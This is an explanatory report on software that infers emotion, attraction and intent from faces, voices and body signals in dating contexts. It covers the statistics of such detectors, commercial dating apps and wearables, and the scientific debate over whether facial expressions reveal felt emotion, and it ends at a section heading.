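# AI systems that read social and romantic cues: scientific validity, manipulation, consent and law

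## How software turns a face, voice or gesture into a judgement

Emotion recognition software estimates what a person feels from cues, which are signs such as a smile, a pause or a lean forward that a camera, microphone or body sensor can pick up. Related systems estimate whether one person is attracted to another, or what someone is about to do. Computer scientists call this work affective computing when it deals with emotions and social signal processing when it deals with how people behave towards each other, though the methods largely overlap. The person read is the person whose cues the system analyses, who may not be the user. For example, a dating coach app that runs through a user's earbuds also picks up their date's voice.

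A camera records light and a microphone records air pressure. Software has to infer a label such as "interested" from those recordings, and a video date is a convenient example of how it does this.

### From a video date to a score

Suppose Ruth and Daniel talk for four minutes on a dating app's video link, and the app estimates whether Daniel is interested in Ruth. Researchers have recorded many conversations of about this length. *Are you really looking at me?* (2019) used 170 four-minute videos of 23 men talking with female research assistants. *Individual and joint body movement assessed by wearable sensing* (Vargas Quiros, Kapcak and colleagues, 2023) analyses 399 three-minute speed dates held in a bar and describes every step in enough detail to follow.

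The video link already supplies picture and sound. Measuring movement, heart rate and skin conductance (a measure of sweating, which rises with arousal) requires a device on the body, so Daniel would have to wear a watch, or an accelerometer like the ones speed daters wore around their necks in Vargas Quiros and colleagues' study. Those accelerometers took 20 readings a second along each of three axes, which would make 4,800 per axis over four minutes. Faulty devices and some unreadable questionnaires cut the study's usable dates from 674 to 399.

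Raw recordings contain too many numbers for a small model, so the software first reduces them to features, which are quantities that a designer thinks may carry information. The standard system for faces is the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It breaks any expression into visible muscle movements called action units. *The other person's smiling amount affects one's smiling response during face-to-face conversations* explains that action unit 1 is a raised inner brow and action unit 9 is a wrinkled nose, and that coders grade the intensity of each unit on a six-point scale that starts at "not active". The commercial program FaceReader does this coding automatically, and validation studies found it about as accurate as certified human coders at detecting action units.

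*The subjective value of genuine smiles guides real-world social behaviour* used a rate of 15 frames a second, at which four minutes of Daniel's face would come to 3,600 frames. The study used FaceReader to count a smile as genuine when action unit 12 (raised lip corners) and action unit 6 (raised cheeks) were active in the same frame, and as polite when the lip corners moved without the cheeks. The software measures the movements, but "genuine" is the researchers' interpretation of them, and psychologists dispute how far such movements reveal what a person actually feels.

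The software can measure pitch, loudness, pauses and the gaps between speakers from the sound track. Gaze is harder to measure. Hoffmann, Schiestl and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing and Receiving Eye-Contact Predicts Mate Choice After a 5-Minute Conversation*, put eye-tracking glasses on both people in a speed date, which captures mutual eye contact directly. *Are you really looking at me?* estimated it from ordinary video alone. Video calls add another difficulty because the camera sits beside the image of the other person's eyes, so when Daniel looks at Ruth on his screen, he appears to look slightly away from her.

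For movement, Vargas Quiros and colleagues derived seven signals from each accelerometer, cut them into windows of 1, 3, 5 and 10 seconds, and computed the mean, the variance and six frequency bands of each window. That gave 224 series per person. Some of their features describe one person, such as whether movement rises or falls over the date. Others describe whether one person's movement tracks the other's, at once or one time step later (synchrony), and whether the pair's movements grow more alike (convergence).

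The names of such features can mislead. When the team paired recordings of men and women who had not been talking to each other, these artificial couples showed as much convergence as the real ones. Most people moved less as the date went on, probably because they had just changed seats when it began, and two people who are both settling into their chairs will appear to converge.

A model then needs labelled examples. The label that a developer treats as the correct answer is called the ground truth. In this study, it came from a booklet in which participants had one minute after each date to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they wanted to see the person again, and to rate the person as a potential friend, a short-term sexual partner and a long-term romantic partner. The researchers converted each rating to a yes or a no, split at the median for each gender. "Interested" therefore meant a rating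 at or above the median for men (or women) in the study, which is quite different from what Ruth would take the word to mean.

Their model was logistic regression, one of the simplest there is. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant to get a sum *z*, and converts that sum into a number between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Training sets the weights so that *p* tends to be high for dates labelled yes and low for dates labelled no. If Daniel's features sum to *z* = 0.94, then *p* is 0.72, and an app could display "interested, 72%". Ruth can treat that as a probability only if about 72 of every 100 dates with the same score are labelled yes. A developer has to check this on people who were not in the training data. When Vargas Quiros and colleagues predicted one person's interest, they kept all of that person's dates out of training, because a model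 can otherwise do well just by learning who tends to like everybody.

### Models that judge the clip directly

A multimodal language model, which accepts images or sound as well as text, lets a developer skip hand-built features. The developer supplies a clip, asks a question in words and gets an answer in words. *Chehre* (2026) tested six such models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.6-Terra. It gave each model 32 evenly spaced frames from each video and asked for the two labels that best described the visible facial expression.

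Thirty-two frames spread over Ruth and Daniel's date would mean one every 7.5 seconds. Google's Live API, which developers use to stream sound and pictures to its Gemini models, accepts continuous audio but at most one image a second, according to Google's *Live API capabilities guide*. That allows at most 240 images for the date, compared with 3,600 for FaceReader, so the Live API can miss a half-second smile that falls between two images.

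In exchange, such a model can use what people say. *Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (2025) used separate models for video, audio and text, and let the system name emotions freely instead of choosing from a fixed list. On the benchmark, video scored 55.6%, text 54.8% and audio 47.2%. Text scored nearly as high as video, which is a reason for caution when a vendor credits a good result to the face.

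A developer who uses a language model instead of logistic regression can't look up which feature raised Daniel's score. The model can generate an explanation of its answer, but that explanation is more generated text and may not describe the computation that produced the answer. The model will also write "72%" if the prompt asks for a figure, but nobody knows how often a "72%" is right until someone compares such figures with outcomes.

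### Emotion, attraction and intent

Emotion is a present state: Daniel is amused, or nervous. Attraction is a response to a particular person, and he might be cheerful all evening without being drawn to anyone. Intent is a plan to act, such as asking Ruth for a second date. He can be attracted to her and have no such plan. (The EU AI Act has its own definition of an emotion recognition system, which takes in intentions as well as emotions.)

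Researchers do not always distinguish between these. Vargas Quiros and colleagues call attraction "notoriously hard to define", and use "attraction" and "interest" interchangeably to mean a desire to maintain or increase contact, whether with friendly, romantic or sexual intentions. This definition combines a feeling with a plan. They also describe a model by the attraction researcher Montoya that separates an affective component, the quality of one's emotional response to someone, from a behavioural component, the tendency to act in a particular way towards them. The two often match, but not always.

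The wording of the question also matters. Among the speed daters, women's wish to see a man again correlated with how highly they rated him as a friend, while men's wish to see a woman again correlated with their romantic and sexual ratings of her. A model that predicts "wants to see you again" therefore predicts something different for women and men.

So each target needs its own ground truth. Felt emotion is usually labelled by self-report, since nobody else has access to what Daniel feels, though he may be polite or may not know. Observer ratings capture perceived emotion, which is the emotion other people attribute to him. The question in *Chehre* concerned the visible expression, and a model could answer it perfectly without any information about what the person felt. In *Are you really looking at me?*, the conversation partner rated the man's eye contact and communication skill, so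 those labels record one participant's impression of another.

The natural ground truth for a person's attraction to a partner is their own report, or whether they choose that partner. Hoffmann and colleagues had 30 men and 30 women attend four speed dates each and recorded whom they chose. An outsider's guess is a poor substitute until someone has tested it. *Can third-party observers detect attraction in others based on subtle nonverbal cues?* tested such guesses with muted 3-, 6- and 9-second clips of blind dates.

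Researchers can check a prediction about someone's intent against what that person later does. *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of whether vision-language models can predict that a person will start interacting with a robot, using footage that stops 16 frames before the interaction begins. In one condition the model received only a cropped picture of the person at that last moment. In the others it received the full panoramic video, with either the picture or a set of coordinates to identify the person. Later behaviour is still an imperfect record of intent, since Daniel may fully intend to write to Ruth and then lose his nerve.

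### What the numbers mean

Vargas Quiros and colleagues counted a date as a match when both people's ratings were classed as a yes, and on average 25% of dates matched. This is the base rate, the proportion of cases tested in which the state to be detected is present. It depends partly on where the team set the cutoff for a yes. If half the men and half the women count as interested, and their interest is mutual no more often than by chance, a quarter of the dates will match.

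Take 1,000 dates at that rate, and an imaginary detector that finds 70% of the matches and correctly rejects 70% of the rest.

| | Detector reports a match | Detector reports no match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real match | 175 | 75 | 250 |
| No match | 225 | 525 | 750 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all readings that are correct, here 700 of 1,000, or 70%. A program that always answered "no match" would reach 75%, so an accuracy figure means little without the base rate.

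Sensitivity is the share of real matches that the detector finds, here 175 of 250. Specificity, as a test statistic, is the share of non-matches that it correctly rejects, here 525 of 750. Research on expressions also uses "specificity" to mean how far an expression, such as a scowl, appears with one emotion and not with other states. This second kind of specificity is a property of faces, so adjusting the software cannot change it.

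Positive predictive value is the share of positive readings that are correct. It is usually the number that someone acting on a single reading needs. In the table it is 175 of 400, or 44%, so the message "it's a match" would be wrong more often than right. If only 10% of dates were real matches, the same detector's positive predictive value would fall to 21%.

Sensitivity and specificity both change when a developer changes the score above which the software reports a match. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on that choice. It is the probability that a randomly picked positive case gets a higher score than a randomly picked negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Vargas Quiros and colleagues got AUCs from about 0.48 to 0.61 when they estimated one person's interest in another. Some researchers write AUC as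 a percentage, which readers can easily mistake for the share of people classified correctly. *Estimating Romantic, Social, and Sexual Attraction by Quantifying Bodily Coordination*, for example, reports an AUC of 73% for one-way social attraction.

Correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no such relation. *Bio-behavioral synchrony is a potential mechanism for mate selection in humans* reports a correlation of 0.51 between a couple's synchrony in skin conductance and their mutual romantic interest, across 42 dates (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.72). Squaring 0.51 gives 0.26, so synchrony accounted for about a quarter of the variation in interest between dates. That is a sizeable link for psychology, but a prediction about Ruth and Daniel based on it could still easily be wrong.

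### What companies sell and what laboratories have built

The maker of the dating app SciMatch claims that a single selfie is enough to detect the psychological traits "your face reflects" and predict whom the user would click with. The app's store listing includes no test of this claim, and according to its release notes, better follow-up questions in the app's chat make profiles accurate sooner. A selfie taken before the user meets someone cannot show a response to that person, so even if the app worked as advertised, it would be predicting attraction rather than detecting it. The venture capital firm GV lists another app, iris Dating, as using AI "to predict attraction" but does not describe a method.

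Apps that advertise voice features mostly use them to interview people. Axios' *AI wants to be your wingman* (2026) describes a phone call with Joey, an AI matchmaker that asked the reporter about politics, family and what time she had got up. Known, in San Francisco, also has users talk to an AI matchmaker, and charges them $15 to secure a date. The matchmaker on Schmooze, an Indian app, talks with users about their personality, values and goals, but according to DatingNews it does not match them by their voices. Known claims that users accept half of the dates it proposes, but this measures their willingness to meet, before either person could show any cues in person.

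Live coaching is also on the market. The Even G2 smart glasses, on sale from $599, can display prompts and suggested answers during a conversation, based on the discussion and documents the wearer has uploaded. T3's *Meta Ray-Ban rival Even Realities brings real-time conversation coaching to smart glasses* does not mention emotion reading. The maker of RizzAgent AI, an iPhone app for dates, claims that the app follows the conversation and whispers advice through Bluetooth earbuds, including "tone calibration tips", but does not explain how it measures tone. RizzGPT offers to analyse "interest level" using only the text of dating-app chats.

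Voice assistants that respond to tone come from much larger companies. Google's Live API has a feature called affective dialog, which adapts the style of Gemini's replies to the speaker's expression and tone. Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* says more cautiously that the model "attempts to understand and respond" to them, and adds that developers need the separate setting only for an older model, not for Gemini 3.8 Live. The feature changes how the assistant speaks but doesn't show the user a label, such as "sad, 60%", that they could correct.

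Wearables mostly read the person who wears them. Nirva, a necklace or bracelet shown at the CES trade fair in January 2026, records the day's conversations and infers the wearer's mood from tone of voice. Tom's Guide's *The ‘Oura for your emotions’ is here* reported that the app also marks the people around the wearer as energizing, neutral or draining. The company planned to ship it in the first half of 2026. The reviewer had seen a demonstration but had not yet tested whether the scores matched anyone's feelings. Emteq's glasses, described in FlowingData's *smart glasses that track activity emotion and what you eat* (2025), track the wearer's facial movements with sensors around the rims.

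Other devices are still research projects. *Doctors built an AI stress pal that picks body signals* (Mangalam, 2026) describes an assistant that uses data from watches, phones and earbuds to detect changes in emotional state and tailor mental-health support. A University of Cincinnati news item, *AJC*, describes a wearable prototype from Vesna Novak's engineering lab that told four conversation scenarios apart with up to 75% accuracy from participants' physiology alone. Guessing among four equally common scenarios would give 25%, so the physiological data did help distinguish them. Doctoral student Iman Chatterjee suggested that "a modified version" of the system could take on the different task of measuring a date's interest.

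## Whether facial expressions reveal felt emotion

Suppose that two minutes into their call Daniel lowers his eyebrows and draws them together, and Ruth's app displays "angry". He may be angry, or he may be straining to hear her over a bad connection. The step from the movement to the label depends on three premises:

1. Angry people usually scowl.
2. People who aren't angry seldom scowl.
3. Both statements hold across cultures, people and situations.

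If all three premises are true, a scowl is good evidence of anger. Psychologists have argued about premises like these for half a century, mostly in studying six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) call inferring emotion from a face a reverse inference and name four criteria it has to meet. Reliability is how often the expression appears when the emotion is present. Specificity is how exclusively the expression goes with that emotion, not the test statistic of the same name. Generalisability is whether a result holds across cultures, groups and situations. Validity requires that the person really was in the emotional state the researchers assigned to them.

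Bayes' rule makes clear why reliability alone isn't enough:

*p*(anger | scowl) = *p*(scowl | anger) × *p*(anger) / *p*(scowl)

The probability that Daniel is angry given that he is scowling, *p*(anger | scowl), is the positive predictive value of a scowl. Most studies of facial movement instead measure *p*(scowl | anger), the probability of a scowl given anger. The two can differ enormously because people also scowl from concentration, confusion or indigestion, which raises *p*(scowl) and lowers *p*(anger | scowl).

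Validity is the hardest of the four to establish. To find out whether angry people scowl, a researcher must first know who is angry, and no measurement of the body or brain can yet show that. Skin conductance, for instance, can rise, fall or stay the same when a person is angry, and it also rises in other emotions. Researchers therefore ask people what they feel, or assume that an insult or a film clip produced the intended emotion, so all research on felt emotion involves some uncertainty about what participants felt.

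### The case for universal expressions

Basic emotion theory holds that a few emotions evolved because they helped our ancestors deal with recurring dangers and opportunities, and that each has a characteristic facial expression that other people can read. *From seeing to showing* (2026) traces the idea to Darwin, who saw facial expression as an adaptation for social communication, and to Paul Ekman, who suggested the name "basic emotions".

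The theory treats each expression as a prototype, a typical set of movements around which real expressions vary. It attributes larger variations to display rules (social conventions about which feelings people may show, and to whom), people's efforts to control their feelings, and cultural "dialects" of expression.

Agreement between countries would prove little if people everywhere had learned their expressions from the same films and magazines. In the 1960s Ekman therefore went to the Fore, a people in the highlands of Papua New Guinea who had much less exposure to Western culture. In an experiment he and Wallace Friesen published in 1971, 189 adults and 130 children heard short stories about emotional events and picked the photograph of a face that matched each one. Barrett and colleagues are sceptical that expressions are universal, but they still class the result as strong support for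 universality.

Ekman also tested whether Americans could recognise emotions posed by Fore people. He asked Fore people to show how their faces would look if they were the person in a story, such as someone whose child had died. He then showed videotapes of nine of them to 34 American students, who chose from six emotion words. The students picked the intended emotion 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger and 46% for disgust, compared with 17% expected from guessing. They scored only 27% for surprise and 18% for fear, which Barrett and colleagues count as no better than chance. A 2026 review, *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, says that Americans recognised these poses "with high accuracy", which fairly describes the results for happiness and sadness but not for fear.

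In 2002 Elfenbein and Ambady pooled 87 experiments with more than 22,000 participants from over 20 cultures. Depending on the emotion, viewers on average chose the predicted label for 72% to 93% of faces from their own culture and 58% to 88% of faces from other cultures. They chose it most often for smiles. Viewers did somewhat worse with faces from other cultures but still far better than chance, as one would expect if cultures shared a common set of expressions with local variations.

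Tracy and Matsumoto reported in 2008 that athletes blind from birth produced expressions that observers reliably read as pride and shame. This rules out simple visual imitation, but not learning through conversation and instruction. A later review by Valente and colleagues found that blind and sighted people make similar spontaneous facial movements during emotional episodes, but that both groups produced the predicted expressions with weak reliability at best.

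Basic emotion theorists have also moved beyond the list of six emotions. Dacher Keltner, Alan Cowen and two colleagues proposed in 2019 that people have "upwards of 20" distinct expressions, including those for awe, embarrassment, pride and sympathy, and that many combine the face with the voice or posture. In Cowen and Keltner's semantic space theory, researchers use statistics to estimate how many separate dimensions they need to describe the emotions people report, and how many of those they can recover from people's faces, rather than starting from a fixed list.

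*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) analyzed 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 evocative video clips. The reactions came mostly from people in North America, Europe and Japan, who also reported what they had felt. Their reports yielded 21 dimensions of emotion, and facial movements predicted at least 12 of them. Similar movements accompanied similar experiences in all three regions, though many movements differed in intensity in Japan.

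This is much better evidence about felt emotion than the recognition studies provide, because the faces were reactions to something and the people making them supplied the labels. But predictions that hold across tens of thousands of reactions can still be very wrong about individual ones, and the study found "massive individual differences" in what people experienced. All three regions are also industrialised, so the result is weak evidence about people with less exposure to Western media.

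### How a list of answers can raise agreement

The high agreement in recognition studies depends partly on the answer format. In 83 of Elfenbein and Ambady's 87 experiments, participants could only choose from a short list of answers, a method known as forced choice.

Someone who thinks a scowling face looks puzzled can't say so if the only options are happiness, sadness, fear, surprise, disgust and anger. They choose anger as the nearest word, and the experimenter records a correct answer. When Carroll and Russell offered other options in 1996 and paired the faces with suitable stories, participants described a scowling face as determined or puzzled, a wide-eyed face as hopeful and a gasping face as pained.

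Participants can also answer by elimination. After a story about an insult, a person choosing between photographs of a smile and a scowl only has to see that the smile is wrong. Most studies included only one pleasant emotion, happiness, so anyone who could tell pleasant from unpleasant would get the smiles right. Participants also tend to choose words they haven't used yet, and they can learn the intended pairings as the faces and words are repeated. Hoemann and colleagues found in 2018 that such a task can make participants appear to recognize invented emotions from made-up expressions.

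In free-labelling studies, people name what a face expresses in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Srinivasan and Martinez asked people in several countries to do this for 35 facial configurations, in their own languages. For the six that most resembled the standard expressions, the expected emotion or a synonym made up about 25% to 49% of the answers. People were clearly not answering at random, but they agreed much less than forced-choice studies suggest.

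Ekman objected to free labelling, arguing that expressions did not evolve to stand for particular words and that researchers have no accepted way to decide which answers count as synonyms. Both points are reasonable, but the first applies equally to having people choose from a list of words, and the second is no reason to expect that better scoring would close so wide a gap.

A deeper limitation, which no answer format can fix, is that nearly all the classic experiments used photographs of people posing. If someone scowls only because a photographer asked them to, a viewer who answers "angry" has recognized the pose but is wrong about what the person feels. In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) distinguish three questions that researchers often confuse: what people's faces do when they feel something, how accurately viewers infer that feeling, and how viewers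 respond to an expression regardless of what the person feels. The classic experiments measure what emotion viewers perceive, whereas Ruth wants to know what Daniel feels.

### What faces do during an emotion

The 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues is the most influential attempt to separate these questions. It drew on more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*. Its five authors came from different theoretical traditions, and some had earlier published experiments that took the standard expressions for granted.

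"Emotional Expressions Reconsidered", a 2019 review, separates studies of how people move their faces from studies of how viewers interpret faces. It grades both on a scale adapted from Haidt and Keltner, two researchers who study basic emotions. If the facial movements or viewers' answers match the predicted emotion 70% to 90% of the time, the evidence counts as strong. Rates of 40% to 69% count as moderate evidence, 20% to 39% as weak, and anything lower as no support. Haidt and Keltner proposed the scale for viewers' answers, so it is debatable whether facial movements should have to meet it. However, the scale suits the practical question, because a program that infers feelings from faces needs rates at least as high as the scale requires.

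| Evidence | Reliability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous movements, adults in industrialised countries | Weak | Unknown |
| Posed expressions, adults in industrialised countries | Weak to strong | Unknown |
| Spontaneous movements, adults in remote societies | Unknown | Unknown |
| Infants and toddlers | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| People blind from birth | Unsupported to weak | Unsupported |
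| Forced choice, viewers in industrialised countries | Moderate to strong | Unknown |
| Free labelling, viewers in industrialised countries | Weak to moderate | Weak |
| Forced choice, viewers in remote societies, since 2008 | Weak to moderate | Unsupported |
| Free labelling, viewers in remote societies, since 2008 | Unsupported | Unsupported |

Most entries in the specificity column are "unknown" because few studies report how often an expression appears without its emotion. For most adults, then, nobody has properly tested the premise that people who aren't angry seldom scowl. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the standard expressions have limited reliability and generalisability and lack specificity. The EU AI Act later cited the same three shortcomings in its criticism of emotion recognition.

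The review's best-known figure is for how often people scowl when angry, which Barrett put at "approximately 25 per cent of the time", The Times reported in *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019). *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021), which Barrett co-wrote, cites the same review for a figure of about 30%. Either figure counts as weak on the Haidt and Keltner scale, and an app that relied on scowling to detect anger would miss most cases.

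Both numbers come from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. A 2018 version of Durán and Fernández-Dols's analysis covered 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the predicted expression in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of emotion averaged 0.31, ranging from 0.06 to 0.45.

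Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, then limited the analysis to studies that had coded complete expressions with the Facial Action Coding System, so that a lowered brow alone no longer counted as anger. The average effect size for co-occurrence fell to 0.13.

Posed expressions fit the theory much better. When Cordaro and colleagues asked students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States to act out emotional situations, the students produced the predicted faces for anger, fear and surprise with moderate to strong reliability. People evidently share a belief about what an angry face looks like, even though they often make a different face when they are angry. Software trained on posed pictures may learn this shared belief very well.

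Recordings of family life provide similar evidence. In a study by Sears and colleagues, videographers filmed families at home over four days, and coders picked out occasions when a child was probably angry, such as a quarrel with a sibling or a parent's refusal. The children raised their voices on 42% of these occasions, whined on about 21% and scowled on only 16%. The researchers thought this made sense for the child, because a parent can ignore a scowl more easily than a whine.

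### What professional actors do with anger

One objection to the laboratory studies is that a film clip or a one-line story gives people little to react to. Le Mau and colleagues therefore used 604 photographs of professional actors responding to detailed scenarios. In one scenario, a biker comes out of a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. The photographs came from two books by Howard Schatz, who also wrote the scenarios.

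The team had 839 people rate the scenarios, without seeing the photographs, for how strongly each evoked 13 emotions. Trained coders recorded the action units in every face. The researchers then compared each face with the predicted expression by means of a match score:

*m* = 2 × (action units in both) / (action units in the face + action units in the prediction)

Suppose the prediction for anger is action units 4, 5, 7 and 23 (lowered brow, raised upper lids, tightened lids and tightened lips), and an actor shows 4, 7 and 25 (parted lips). Two units overlap, so *m* = 4/7, or 0.57. A perfect match scores 1, and the team counted scores between 0.4 and 0.7 as moderate.

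The match was below 0.4 for most emotions. Happiness had a median of 0.50, and fear and surprise each had 0.44. Awe scored highest at 0.63, but only two scenarios evoked it. The match was no better for stronger emotion, averaging 0.30 in the 444 most intense scenarios and 0.32 in the full set.

The actors scowled in about 30% of the anger scenarios, and about half of all their scowls accompanied some other emotion. Anger scenarios made up 128 of the 604, or 21%, so seeing a scowl in a photograph would raise the estimated probability of anger from 21% to about 50%.

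The actors weren't necessarily angry, and they were posing for a camera. They may also have avoided the obvious expression because it seemed clichéd. The study is therefore better evidence about how skilled people portray emotion than about how felt anger changes a face. But it weakens the argument that posed expressions support basic emotion theory, since the expressions matched the theory poorly once the actors had a detailed situation to work with.

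### Fieldwork since 2008

Until 2008, the claim that people everywhere recognise the six expressions rested largely on three publications covering four samples from only three peoples: the Fore, the Dani of New Guinea and the Sadong of Borneo. The researchers used forced-choice tasks, but Sorenson, who worked with Ekman and Friesen, later complicated this evidence with his account of the fieldwork. He reported that participants sometimes answered with an action ("she is just looking") or an opinion ("he is stupid"), and that the researchers then asked them for a word that named a feeling.

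Carlos Crivelli and colleagues showed Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea the photographs of Fore people in daily life that Ekman had offered as examples of the basic expressions. The islanders did not give Ekman's labels more often than chance, whether they answered freely or picked from nine words.

Americans tend to see a gasping face with wide eyes as frightened, but Trobriand Islanders consistently saw it as a threat, the face of someone about to attack. The islanders agreed with one another, so they had clearly understood the task. If software labelled the expression "fear", its user could wrongly conclude that the person posed no danger.

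Maria Gendron and colleagues tested the Hadza of Tanzania, some of whom still live by hunting and gathering. Fifty-four Hadza heard a story and chose which of two photographed faces matched it. They picked the predicted face more often than chance only when one face looked pleasant and the other unpleasant. They could read valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a state is) but did not reliably tell one unpleasant emotion from another.

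In a free-labelling test, 43 Hadza participants called scowling faces angry 65% of the time, but they also often called frowning, nose-wrinkling and gasping faces angry. The label wasn't specific to scowling, so the result is weak support for a universal expression of anger.

The Hadza who had been to school or spoke Swahili gave the predicted answers more consistently, and Sorenson had found a similar pattern among the Fore. This suggests that people learn the standard expressions through contact with other cultures. But school also teaches people how to take tests, and the studies can't separate the two explanations.

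The newer fieldwork isn't unanimous. Tracy and Robins reported in 2008 that the Dioula of Burkina Faso matched words to faces above chance, with strong agreement for happiness and weak agreement for anger and fear. All these studies, however, concern how people read faces. When Barrett and colleagues published their review, they had found no study that measured how people in a remote society move their own faces during an emotion, so neither side had direct evidence on the most important part of the universality claim.

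### Two rival accounts

Basic emotion theory attributes this variation in facial expressions mainly to outside influences, such as display rules, that alter an underlying expression. Two rival accounts explain the variation without assuming an underlying expression.

According to Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, "anger" names a varied collection of episodes rather than one state with its own facial programme. In each episode, the brain uses past experience and culturally learned concepts to interpret what is happening in the body and around it, and prepares actions to suit. An angry person might scowl at a rival, smile at a customer and keep a blank face in court. Under this theory, anger has no true expression, so none of these faces is a distorted version of one.

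Behavioural ecology, which the psychologist Alan Fridlund set out in the 1990s, treats facial movements as social signals that influence other people by indicating what the signaller may do next. A scowl warns that an attack may follow if the other person doesn't back off, and a smile signals a readiness to be friendly, whatever the signaller feels. The Trobriand reading of the gasping face as a threat fits this account well.

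If happiness produces smiles, winners should smile as soon as they win, whereas if smiles are signals, they should smile when there is someone to smile at. Crivelli and colleagues looked for the smile with raised cheeks, which researchers often count as genuine, in judo fighters who had just won a match. In their first study, 8 of 55 winners produced it, all during a social interaction, and in the second, 25 of 119 did. Whether fighters were facing an audience predicted the smile better than how happy they reported being. Fernández-Dols and Ruiz-Belda had earlier found a similar pattern in Olympic medallists, who smiled on the podium when they faced the public but not when they turned towards the flag.

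Basic emotion theorists can reply that athletes follow display rules, such as the custom of staying composed in front of a flag. This may well be true, but theorists could invoke a display rule to explain almost any failed prediction, so the reply is convincing only if the theory specifies beforehand when a rule will apply.

Infants are a useful test because they can't yet mask their feelings to suit an occasion. Bennett and colleagues filmed one-year-olds in situations meant to provoke particular emotions. When an adult held down a baby's arm to make it angry, 24% of the babies showed the predicted anger expression and 54% showed the surprise expression. When a masked stranger approached, 13% showed the fear expression and 37% showed the joy expression. Display rules, the social norms about which feelings to show, can't explain these results. Perhaps the situations didn't provoke the intended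 emotions, or perhaps consistent expressions develop later, as many inherited traits do. But the results rule out the simple version of the theory, in which each emotion comes with a working facial signal from the start.

### Replies and newer evidence

*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), basic emotion theorists' reply to the meta-analyses, accepts the data that Durán and Fernández-Dols collected but rejects their conclusion that emotions and expressions have no meaningful association. It points out that the link is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of social and personality psychology. It also objects to some of their exclusions, such as omitting from the main analyses studies that follow the same person through several emotions, and not counting amusement as happiness.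 It argues that a more complete set of studies would give even larger effects.

This reply refutes the view that faces carry no information about feelings, but it doesn't justify inferring what someone feels from a single face. A correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 10% of the variation, which can be impressive in a field where outcomes usually have many small causes, but leaves about 90% unexplained.

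The figures from Le Mau and colleagues imply that actors scowled in about 30% of the anger scenarios and roughly 8% of the others. Suppose the same rates held on video dates, and that people on dates were angry 2% of the time. Out of 1,000 moments, 20 would be angry and produce 6 scowls, and the other 980 would produce about 79. Only 7% of scowls would indicate anger. Anger would still be three to four times as likely during a scowl as at an average moment, so a psychologist could truthfully report a substantial association even though Ruth's app was wrong about 93 of every 100 scowls it read as anger.

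Another reply is that critics are attacking a view few basic emotion theorists hold, that every emotion has a fixed face. Keltner and Cordaro wrote in 2017 that "there is no one-to-one correspondence" between particular facial movements and every experience of an emotion. Barrett and colleagues quote this line, but they object that many researchers accept variation in principle and then publish experiments and charts with one face per emotion, which software companies take literally. This seems right about the charts. However, the theory that allows variation should be tested on its own predictions, and a low rate of complete textbook scowls doesn't test those.

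Recent work has begun to record spontaneous expressions, with mixed results. *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which more than 75% of spontaneous expressions of the six basic emotions did not fit the prototype for that emotion. Human observers typically classify between 15% and 65% of such expressions correctly, and they do better with moving faces than with stills. Most of the classic research used still photographs, so it may have underestimated how much people can learn from a moving face.

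*More than just smiling* (2026) studied positive emotions in natural settings, whereas earlier researchers had mostly relied on poses or studied one emotion at a time. It cautiously concludes that several of these emotions may have discernible facial patterns, including moral elevation, which is feeling uplifted by someone else's goodness. This favours Cowen and Keltner's view that the old list of six emotions hid real distinctions. However, a pattern found across a group can still be a poor guide to one person's feelings.

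### What the two sides agree on

Barrett and colleagues accept that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than they would by chance. They also think that infants' faces, together with their voices and movements, give consistent signs of distress, interest and arousal. Basic emotion theorists accept that the same emotion can look different from one occasion to the next. The two sides still disagree about whether a common expression underlies the variation.

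Both sides also accept that context changes what a face means. *Context Reconsidered* gives the famous example of a photograph cropped to show only a woman's face. The full picture shows Serena Williams triumphant after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open, and the same facial movements take on a different emotional meaning.

Le Mau and colleagues measured this effect by having one group rate the actors' faces alone and another rate each face together with its scenario. The scenario influenced the combined ratings more than the face did. Those ratings correlated at 0.74 on average with ratings of the scenario alone, and at 0.56 with ratings of the face alone.

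Barrett and colleagues do not rule out that machines could one day do better. They suggest following individuals through many situations and combining facial movements with voice, posture, bodily signals and a record of what is happening around them. To learn what Daniel's scowl usually means, such a system would have to collect far more about him than a picture of his face.

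## What emotion recognition accuracy scores measure

Suppose Daniel smiles politely through a story that bores him. Ten people watch a recording of him, and all label him "amused". An emotion recognition system also outputs "amused", and its developer counts this as correct. If the system had output "bored", which is what Daniel felt, the developer would have counted an error.

Most emotion benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) use observers' judgments as the correct answers, so a high accuracy score shows that the system agrees with observers. Whether the system also detects what people felt depends on how often the observers were right, and most benchmarks include no self-reports to check this.

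### From a recording to a label

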